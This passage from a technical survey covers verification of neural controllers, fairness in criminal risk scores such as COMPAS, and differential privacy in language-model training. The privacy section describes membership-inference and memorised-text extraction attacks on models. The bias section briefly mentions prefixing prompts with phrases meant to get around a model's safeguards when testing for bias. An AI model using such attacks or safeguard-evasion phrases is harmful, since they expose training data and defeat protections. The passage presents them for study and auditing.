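| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor, exact state | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, laser scanner | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

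In the last row, the region grew 164-fold but still fills only about 0.1% of B. With eight variables, both figures look more extreme as volumes than as lengths. A 164-fold increase corresponds to stretching the region by a factor of 1.9 in each direction, and a box with 0.1% of B's volume has sides about 43% as long as B's.

Verification takes far more computation as the number of variables grows. The verifier examined 12 boxes for the pendulum with the exact state and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with the scanner. Without the boxes from training, the quadrotor check did not finish in 12 hours. Training also gets harder. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that the region of attraction takes up a vanishing share of the box as variables are added, so random sampling almost never hits it. Its method searches for useful states instead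 and enlarges the box during training.

Verifiers are also improving. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new technique for discarding parts of the problem had cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half. The 2026 competition included a Lyapunov benchmark for a quadrotor, with 80 instances that each cover a ring of states where V lies between two values. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any instance, though NNV and PyRAT found nine and eight of the counterexamples. A tool that does well on image classifiers may therefore be of little use for proving stability.

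### Closed loops over a limited time

Another way to check a controller is to calculate every state the machine could reach within a few seconds. This needs no Lyapunov function, but it proves nothing about what happens after that. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition without a ranking, compares tools for this task every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for the three tools that update the controller at fixed intervals, as a real computer would.

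| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | refuted, 5.6 s | refuted, 1.2 s | refuted, 0.4 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown |
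| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |

The quadrotor model has 12 variables, and the quadrotor must hold a given height at the end of a five-second flight. JuliaReach could prove this only when the starting ranges were reduced to a hundredth of their original width. The second double-pendulum controller is labelled "more robust" but has to meet a stricter requirement, so its failure doesn't show that it is worse than the first. Robust training for the obstacle task uses sets of states instead of single states, and it made CORA's proof about 180 times faster.

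Several failures come from bounds that grow at every step. Suppose a tool bounds the two terms of the one-variable example separately, for starting states between −1 and 1. The term 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2 and the correction between −0.6 and 0.6, so the tool bounds the next state between −1.8 and 1.8. The bounds grow to ±2.76 and ±3.91 over the next two steps, although the real state shrinks by 40% per step. The competition's tools track how the correction depends on the state, but imperfectly. In a spacecraft-docking task, CORA's simulated flights looked stable while its computed range grew rapidly, and no tool solved the task.

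Frequent updates make this worse. One benchmark requires a cart to balance a pole almost perfectly after eight seconds, with a new command every 0.02 seconds. CORA proved this only for starting ranges 40% as wide as intended, which cover 2.6% of the intended volume, and no tool proved it for the full ranges. The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, so the difficulty comes mainly from the repeated interaction with the machine.

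### When the model of the machine is wrong

All these proofs use equations for the machine, which engineers call the plant, and they hold only for the plant those equations describe. If the state in the one-variable example really grows by 25% per step instead of 20%, the second equilibrium moves from 3 to 2.4. A state that starts at 2.5 then diverges, although the original analysis put it inside the region of attraction. If the growth is 60% or more, the controller cannot bring any nonzero state back to the equilibrium at 0.

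Such differences are common. Yang and colleagues assume exact measurements, with uncertainty only about the starting state, and treat time as a series of steps. In the Lyapunov benchmark, the plant is itself a small ReLU network trained to approximate a quadrotor. In ARCH-COMP, a detail of timing reversed a verdict. Three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its requirement, but the fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and under this assumption the pendulum fails. When it starts in one corner of the permitted range, its angle is too large and does not come down in time.

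The usual reply is to include the error in the proof. Engineers add an unknown disturbance w to the equations and require the conditions to hold for every w up to some bound. In the example,

x_{t+1} = 1.2 · x_t + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

the state now approaches the equilibrium from anywhere between −2.5 and 2.5. But it may never reach 0, because the disturbance can keep it anywhere up to 0.25 away. A larger bound shrinks the first range and widens the second. At |w| ≤ 0.4 they meet at 1, and no guarantee remains.

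Convergence is still possible when the bound on the disturbance depends on the state. An error of 5 percentage points in the growth rate is a disturbance of at most 0.05 · |x|, which vanishes at the equilibrium, so the controller still brings the state to 0 from anywhere between −2.4 and 2.4. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains controllers for disturbances of this kind. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) allows disturbances of up to 25% of the controller's command, such as those from a motor that is always up to a quarter too weak or too strong. For a pendulum, it first proved stability over a region with an area of 6.0, in units of angle times speed. Retraining the function that plays the role of V, without changing the controller, increased the area to 7.1.

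The same idea can cover errors in the network itself. Model predictive control plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step, which is slow, so developers train networks to imitate it. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the network's imitation error as a disturbance. If the original controller tolerates disturbances up to a certain size, and the network's error is proven never to exceed that size, the original's guarantees also hold for the network.

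A verifier can prove a bound on the imitation error, because the neural network and the controller it imitates are both known functions. A bound on the effects of wind, friction or a worn motor has to come from measurements of the real machine, and a gust stronger than any in the data can exceed it.

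## Fairness: risk scores for criminal defendants

Many courts in the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One of the most common is COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe. It converts a defendant's answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 there was a dispute over whether these scores were fair, in which both sides had correct figures but reached opposite conclusions.

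### The COMPAS dispute

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, compares the scores of 7,214 Broward County defendants with their arrests over the following two years. It counts a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, and a new arrest as reoffending. The table shows the results for Black and white defendants.

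| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share with a medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False-positive rate: medium or high scores among those who did not reoffend | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate: low scores among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value: reoffenders among those with a medium or high score | 63.0% | 59.1% |

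Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who reoffended, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups, as the last row shows. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that this held approximately in ProPublica's data at every cutoff from 4 upwards, but that false-positive and miss rates differed between the groups at those cutoffs.

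Each side was right by its own measure. ProPublica compared the scores of people who had the same outcome. Northpointe's measure, which compares the outcomes of people with the same score, suits a judge, who knows the score but not the outcome. In its reply to the company, ProPublica argued that defendants see the matter very differently, especially those whom the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals.

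ProPublica's dataset also contains too many reoffenders, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false-positive and miss rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but predictive values do. If the error rates for all defendants stay the same, the share of people with medium or high scores who reoffend falls from 61% to about 52%.

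### Group fairness as conditions on probabilities

Let A be a defendant's group. Let Y be 1 if the defendant reoffends and Ŷ be 1 if the tool predicts it, with both 0 otherwise. Three common definitions of group fairness require the following equations for any two groups a and b:

- demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b);
- equalised odds: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 0 and y = 1;
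- predictive parity: Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).

Demographic parity compares only the groups' predictions. COMPAS violates it, since 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Chouldechova considers this criterion suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Equalised odds, ProPublica's criterion, requires the groups to have equal false-positive rates and equal miss rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only people who deserve the favourable decision, such as qualified job applicants.

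Predictive parity was Northpointe's criterion. Calibration, a related condition, requires each score to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in both groups. A calibrated tool can still violate predictive parity if most of one group's defendants labeled risky score 5 and most of the other's score 10.

### Chouldechova's identity

Simple arithmetic links the two sides' measures. Let p be a group's base rate, v the predictive value and m the miss rate. Reoffenders whom the tool flags make up p · (1 − m) of the group. They are a share v of everyone it flags, so the people it flags wrongly make up p · (1 − m) · (1 − v)/v of the group. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives

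false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · (1 − m).

Suppose a tool has the same predictive value, 0.6, and the same miss rate, 0.35, for two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so the tool flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders. Since they make up 60% of everyone it flags, the tool also flags about 217 of the 500 other people, a false-positive rate of 0.43. In the second group, the base rate is 0.4. The tool flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and about 173 of the 600 others, a false-positive rate of 0.29.

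The 14-percentage-point difference in false-positive rates follows from the base rates alone. In Broward County the difference was 21 points, because the miss rates also differed. A developer can make one measure equal across the groups, but another then becomes unequal. Setting both false-positive rates to 0.35 while keeping the predictive value at 0.6 gives miss rates of about 0.48 in the first group and 0.21 in the second. Setting all false-positive and miss rates to 0.35 satisfies equalised odds, but the predictive values become 0.65 and 0.55. A judge who knew these predictive values would have a reason to treat people with the same prediction differently depending on their group.

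### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in either group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% reoffend;
- balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups;
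- balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that a tool can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short argument shows why. Let s0 be the average score of people who do not reoffend and s1 the average score of those who do. The balance conditions make these averages the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate p, so

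p = p · s1 + (1 − p) · s0, or p · (1 − s1) = (1 − p) · s0.

If s0 is 0, then s1 must be 1, so the prediction is perfect. If s0 is not 0, then p/(1 − p) = s0/(1 − s1). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict crime perfectly, and when base rates are equal, a tool can meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, which does not help a judge distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the exceptions. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so replacing COMPAS with a better algorithm or with the judgement of experienced officials would not remove the conflict.

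The effect on defendants depends on how a court uses the scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. The difference in average penalty between two groups is the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties, multiplied by the difference in the share of each group scored high-risk. If the penalties were 0 and 10 months and the false-positive rates were ProPublica's, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

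### Fairness between individuals

Group criteria allow arbitrary treatment of individuals. A developer could equalise the false-positive rates, for instance, by raising the scores of randomly chosen white defendants. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed a definition of individual fairness under which similar people must get similar treatment. Let f(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x, and let D(x, x′) measure how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. The condition is

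for all x and x′: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ D(x, x′).

This is a Lipschitz condition like the one used for robustness, except that people have to agree on D. Consider two defendants aged 20 and 40 who have each been in trouble once before. Age was the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score in ProPublica's analysis, and defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get one as middle-aged defendants with similar records. A large difference between the two defendants' scores is fair if D is large for this pair, as someone who thinks age is a legitimate factor would make it, but unfair to someone who makes D small because they think courts should not punish people for being young.

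Dependency fairness avoids this problem by comparing only people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as race. If a is the attribute and x is everything else about the person, the condition is

for all x, a and a′: f(x, a) = f(x, a′).

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) call this condition causal fairness in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, while others call it individual fairness.

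Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, object that a developer can trivially satisfy dependency fairness by withholding the protected attribute from the model. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so it satisfies dependency fairness for race regardless of its error rates. Urban and colleagues point out that a model can still use a postcode or first name as a proxy for the missing attribute.

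Ignoring an attribute can also make scores less fair. Broward County used the same test for men and women, although Northpointe offered a separate one for women. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who assumed that a high score meant the same risk for both sexes would have overestimated the risk from women.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, also takes indirect effects into account. It requires

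Pr(Ŷ_a = 1 | x, a) = Pr(Ŷ_a′ = 1 | x, a),

where Ŷ_a′ is the prediction that this same person would have received with attribute a′ instead of a. Everything that depends on the attribute changes with it. Suppose a tool flags anyone with at least three earlier arrests, and heavier policing has added one arrest to the record of everybody in group b. A person in group b with three arrests would have had only two in the other group, so the tool violates counterfactual fairness. It satisfies dependency fairness, which keeps the number of arrests fixed.

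This verdict requires a causal model, an account of which factors influence which others. Another analyst might argue that the additional arrest reflects an additional crime, not policing. Both accounts can fit the same arrest records, so the records alone cannot show which is right. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a compromise in which gender may affect a job offer through selected factors, such as a college degree, but not directly. This compromise requires someone to decide which factors are acceptable.

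### Verifying group fairness

A proof of group fairness needs a population model, which is a probability distribution that describes the people the tool will assess. The loan network shows that the result can depend on this model. Suppose the incomes and debts of group A are spread evenly between 0 and 4. The bank then approves 26.6% of the group. If group B has the same range of debts but incomes only up to 3.5, the bank approves 21.9% of it, or 82% of group A's rate. If group B's incomes reach only 3, its approval rate is 16.7%, or 63% of group A's. Under a rule that requires group B's rate to be at least 80% of group A's, the network would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

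FairSquare, a tool that Albarghouthi and colleagues presented in 2017, divides the possible inputs into boxes on which the decision is constant and adds up the boxes' probabilities. The results are exact proofs, but the largest neural network in its benchmark had only 37 parameters.

Bastani and colleagues' tool, VeriFair, instead draws random people from the population model and counts the decisions. In one of their examples, an employer makes an offer to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. Men average 15 years of experience and women 10, with a standard deviation of 5 for both, and college rank has the same distribution for both. About 98% of men and 84% of women receive offers. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.86, which passes the 80% rule.

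VeriFair keeps sampling until the chance of a wrong verdict is below a chosen limit. It may never stop if the true ratio is exactly 0.8. It uses bounds that hold however often it checks the results, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. With a limit of one in ten billion, VeriFair took 697 seconds to verify a network with about 16 million parameters that recognises hand-drawn sketches.

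Boetius and colleagues return to exact proofs, using branch-and-bound to split the input region into boxes. Boxes where the answer is always yes raise the lower bound on the approval rate, and boxes where it is always no reduce the upper bound. Suppose the tool has shown that one group's approval rate is between 20% and 22% and the other's is between 26% and 27%. The ratio is then between 0.74 and 0.85, so the tool must split further to determine whether the ratio reaches 0.8. This method takes less than a minute on problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes.

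Exact proofs are still not feasible for large models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that audits of modern models usually rely on heuristic testing, while formal methods are typically limited to smaller models. Greater precision would also not remove the main uncertainty, which is whether the population model describes the real applicants. A one-in-ten-billion chance of error is negligible by comparison.

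### Verifying pairs of individuals

Dependency fairness doesn't require a model of the population. Like monotonicity, it compares two runs, so a verifier can check it on a product network. Urban and colleagues' tool, Libra, splits the input region along every input except the sensitive one, then works backwards from each decision to find the people who receive it. In a small credit network with age as the sensitive input, Libra proved fairness for the lower half of loan amounts. It found that age affects the decision for loans that make up 21% of the input region. Its analysis was inconclusive for the largest quarter of loans.

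Fairify, a later tool, turns the network and the fairness condition into logical formulas for a solver. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) report that Fairify found counterexamples for 19 of 25 classifiers and could not decide the other six.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates the share of the input region on which a network is provably fair, because a single counterexample gives little information about how common unfair decisions are. It takes a box, meaning a range of values for each input except the sensitive attribute, and computes the range of outputs separately for each value of that attribute. If both ranges lie on the same side of the cutoff, everyone in the box gets the same decision regardless of the attribute. If they lie on opposite sides, everyone in the box is treated unfairly. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the box.

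One example is a small hiring network with 30 possible pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. For interview scores of 4 or 5, the output is between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. These outputs are all above the cutoff of 0, so all of these applicants get a positive decision, and the tool certifies 12 of the 30 pairs at once.

Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on 32 networks, with 30 minutes for each. The table shows the lowest and highest share that each tool certified as fair.

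| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Fairify | FairQuant | FairQuant's longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 71 s |
| German credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 32 s |
| Adult income, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 8 min |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 101 s |

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks, so none of them is completely fair in this sense. Kim and colleagues also tried α,β-CROWN on a product network, where the tool found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness.

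The percentages are shares of possible inputs, not of real people. One of the credit networks has more than 435 trillion possible combinations of answers, most of which will never occur. Kim and colleagues trained the COMPAS networks on ProPublica's data, using six inputs, so these networks are not Northpointe's product. We can't infer their false-positive rates even from a certified share of 98%, since race can affect the other five inputs.

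The definition becomes harder to satisfy if the two people may also differ slightly in other respects, because some pair will then fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. The same problem arises with global robustness, and Athavale and colleagues address both with a confidence threshold.

Fairness can also be a goal of training. Zhang and Sun start with a network whose weights are close to zero, verify that it is fair, and then train it with updates that keep it fair. The updates use randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes give a random answer to a sensitive question. The finished network needs no further verification, and training is much faster than with methods that run a verifier throughout. However, a function that satisfies dependency fairness for every input ignores the sensitive attribute, so a developer could obtain the same guarantee by removing that attribute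 from the inputs. Verification is more useful when the attribute has a legitimate role for some people. Urban and colleagues give the example of a lender that may consider age only above a certain threshold.

None of these checks covers errors in the training labels. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white offenders for the same behaviour, a model trained on arrests will learn that difference. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) looks for a few changes to the training labels that would reverse the decision about a particular person. If changing a small number of suspect labels is enough, that person has grounds to challenge the decision.

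### Bias certificates for language models

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that tests of language models are typically empirical. A certificate of bias for such a model is therefore a statistical estimate.

In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues introduced a method for estimating the probability that a language model's answers are unbiased. It uses a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as the same question about a man and a woman. The same randomly chosen text, such as a known phrase for getting around a model's safeguards, is put in front of each prompt, and a separate detector judges whether the answers show bias. Repeating this with many random texts gives a confidence interval for the probability of unbiased answers. If 50 independent trials show no bias, the probability is at least 94% with 95% confidence.

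The certificate applies only to the chosen prompts and to random texts from the same source. It also depends on the detector, which may miss subtle bias or flag harmless differences. Unlike dependency fairness, it does not require identical answers, which would make little sense for a question about pregnancy.

### What the law measures

Under the four-fifths rule, used in American employment law since 1978, federal agencies generally see evidence of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule is an approximate form of demographic parity. It does not apply to bail, but the COMPAS scores would fall short of it if a low score counted as selection, since 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants had low scores, a ratio of 0.63.

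The ratio is evidence but does not settle a case, because an employer can defend a test with unequal results by showing that the job requires it. The rule has also lost some force since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order did not repeal.

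New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

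Enforcement has been weak. The city agency responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Neither rule requires equal error rates. This is partly because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so nobody can calculate how many the tool rejected wrongly.

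### Whether a statistic can settle what is just

Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The same figures can be objectionable in one setting and harmless in another. Federal probation officers use a risk score called PCRA to decide who needs more supervision and support, so a high score can bring help instead of a longer sentence. If COMPAS had been used this way, its false positives would have been people who received unnecessary help, and the white reoffenders it rated low risk would have had more reason to complain.

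A policy can also satisfy a criterion and be plainly unjust. A court that detained every defendant would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, because both groups would have a false-positive rate of 100% and a miss rate of zero. None of the criteria covers whether a court should detain people for crimes they have not yet committed.

The usual reply is that statistics cannot make the moral choice but can make it explicit. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any one criterion. Their theorem shows that a county with unequal base rates cannot meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria, so its officials have to decide which errors matter more. Choosing a cutoff requires a similar judgement. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as serious as a false positive. A county that accepts the higher figure will flag many more people, and it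 can use the identity to calculate how many harmless defendants in each group it will wrongly flag.

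## Privacy: a language model trained with differential privacy

A verifier can check most of the properties discussed so far by examining the finished model, sometimes along with a description of the people or machine it will interact with. This information is not enough to show whether a model leaks its training records, because that depends on how the model would have turned out with different training data.

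Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its ten employees as $50,000. Anyone who knows that nine of the salaries add up to $430,000 can work out that the tenth is $70,000. Now suppose the company adds random noise of around $5,000 to the true average before publishing it, and the result is again $50,000. The same calculation still gives $70,000, but the true salary could easily be $50,000 higher or lower. The published number is the same in both cases, but it reveals the salary only in the first. Similarly, private and non-private training can produce identical weights.

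### Memorisation and membership inference

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To test for memorisation, researchers often give a model 50 tokens from its training data and check whether it outputs exactly the next 50. The text has to be hard to guess, since a model can correctly continue a list of consecutive numbers without having memorised it.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested had not memorised most of the books. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could extract almost the whole text.

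In membership inference, an attacker only tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful in itself, for example if all the records come from patients of one clinic. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with 10 million to a billion parameters. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection of texts, so any given text is in the training data of about half the models. Suppose the models trained on a text have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and the others 2.4. If the model under attack has a loss of 2.05, it was probably trained on the text.

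Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 for each attack. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553. Repeating the data increased the risk. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when training made two passes through half the data instead of one pass through all of it.

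Some earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they compared training texts with newer ones, so the attacks may have detected newer subject matter rather than membership. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well membership inference works on a text and whether the text can be extracted. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. A better attack could also reveal leaks that both tests miss, so ruling out every attack requires a guarantee about the training procedure.

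### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of a random procedure. Let M be the procedure, such as a method of training, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one record. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, state the condition as

Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) is in S) + δ, for every set S of possible results.

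The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the protection.

Randomised response, the survey technique mentioned under fairness, is the simplest example. A researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. A cheat therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0.

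A "yes" is therefore only weak evidence that a person has cheated. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a neighbour had cheated should raise that estimate to 25% after hearing "yes". The researcher can still estimate the share of the group that has cheated, because if that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% say "yes", the estimate is 30%.

The protection weakens with repetition. If the researcher asks the same question again and people toss new coins, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer, so ε doubles to about 2.2. In general, the total ε for several releases is at most the sum of their separate ε values, a rule known as composition. Developers therefore treat ε as a budget, and programs called privacy accountants calculate tighter totals than addition gives. Further work on a released result does not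 increase ε as long as it does not use the original data again. So if a training procedure is private, questioning the finished model any number of times does not weaken the guarantee.

The term δ allows for rare results that break the e^ε limit. This allowance is necessary for Gaussian noise because a few extremely unlikely values can be far more probable with one dataset than with the other. But the definition also permits much worse failures, since a program that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies it with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 1/1,000,000, this program would publish one person's record on average, so δ should normally be well below one divided by the number of records.

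### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for each example in a batch, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step. DP-SGD changes this procedure so that no example can have much influence:

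1. It draws a random batch, in which each example has the same small chance of taking part.
2. It calculates each example's gradient u separately and clips it to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖u‖).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ · C to every entry, and divides by the expected batch size B.
4. It uses this noisy average to update the weights, and the accountant adds the cost of the step to the total.

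With C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, to (0.6, 0.8). Without clipping, one unusual example could move the weights by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide its effect.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters that it released in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with σ = 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill about 12.7 billion such sequences. Each sequence therefore had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch, and was used about four times on average.

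This random selection provides much of the privacy protection, because an attacker does not know which steps used a given sequence. If a single step had used every sequence with the same noise, that step alone would have had an ε of about 11. The accountant's total ε for all 100,000 steps was 2.

The noise makes large batches necessary. Spread over a billion weights, noise with σ = 0.614 has a total length of about 19,000 · C. The sum of 2,000 clipped gradients is at most 2,000 · C long, much shorter than the noise, whereas the sum of half a million can be much longer. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, therefore recommends training a much smaller model with much larger batches than developers would use without differential privacy. It also reports that a larger ε brings little benefit unless the developer adds computation or data.

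### VaultGemma's guarantee and its cost

The finished model has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Since e² is about 7.4, someone who thought it equally likely that a sequence was or was not in the training data could become at most 88% sure that it was, leaving δ aside. This δ is slightly above one divided by the number of sequences, so a procedure that published one or two sequences in full could still satisfy the definition. DP-SGD does not fail in this way because its guarantee weakens gradually, and the same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

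The cost is a much weaker model. The table shows scores from the technical report, in percent, next to what random guessing would achieve.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
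| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is a non-private Google model of about the same size. VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2, so privacy may not explain the whole difference between them. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Sinha and McKenna say private training is about five years behind ordinary training. The largest loss is in factual recall, as expected, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single text.

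Private training can also make models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles that included 124 on AI topics, mostly too new for its original training data. They then asked it to write articles on those topics and checked the claims. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims were correct. Fine-tuning without privacy raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The noise had spread probability more evenly over possible next tokens, including wrong ones. Private models often replaced the facts they had failed to learn with false ones instead of leaving them out. They learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data.

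VaultGemma was the largest open model with fully private training when Google released it, and it is still the standard example. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their privately pretrained model in September 2026, as did *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) in November. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has also privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion parameters. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presents a similar procedure for companies that want to train models on their own data. The guarantee from private fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data, and the model may already have memorised private text during its original training.

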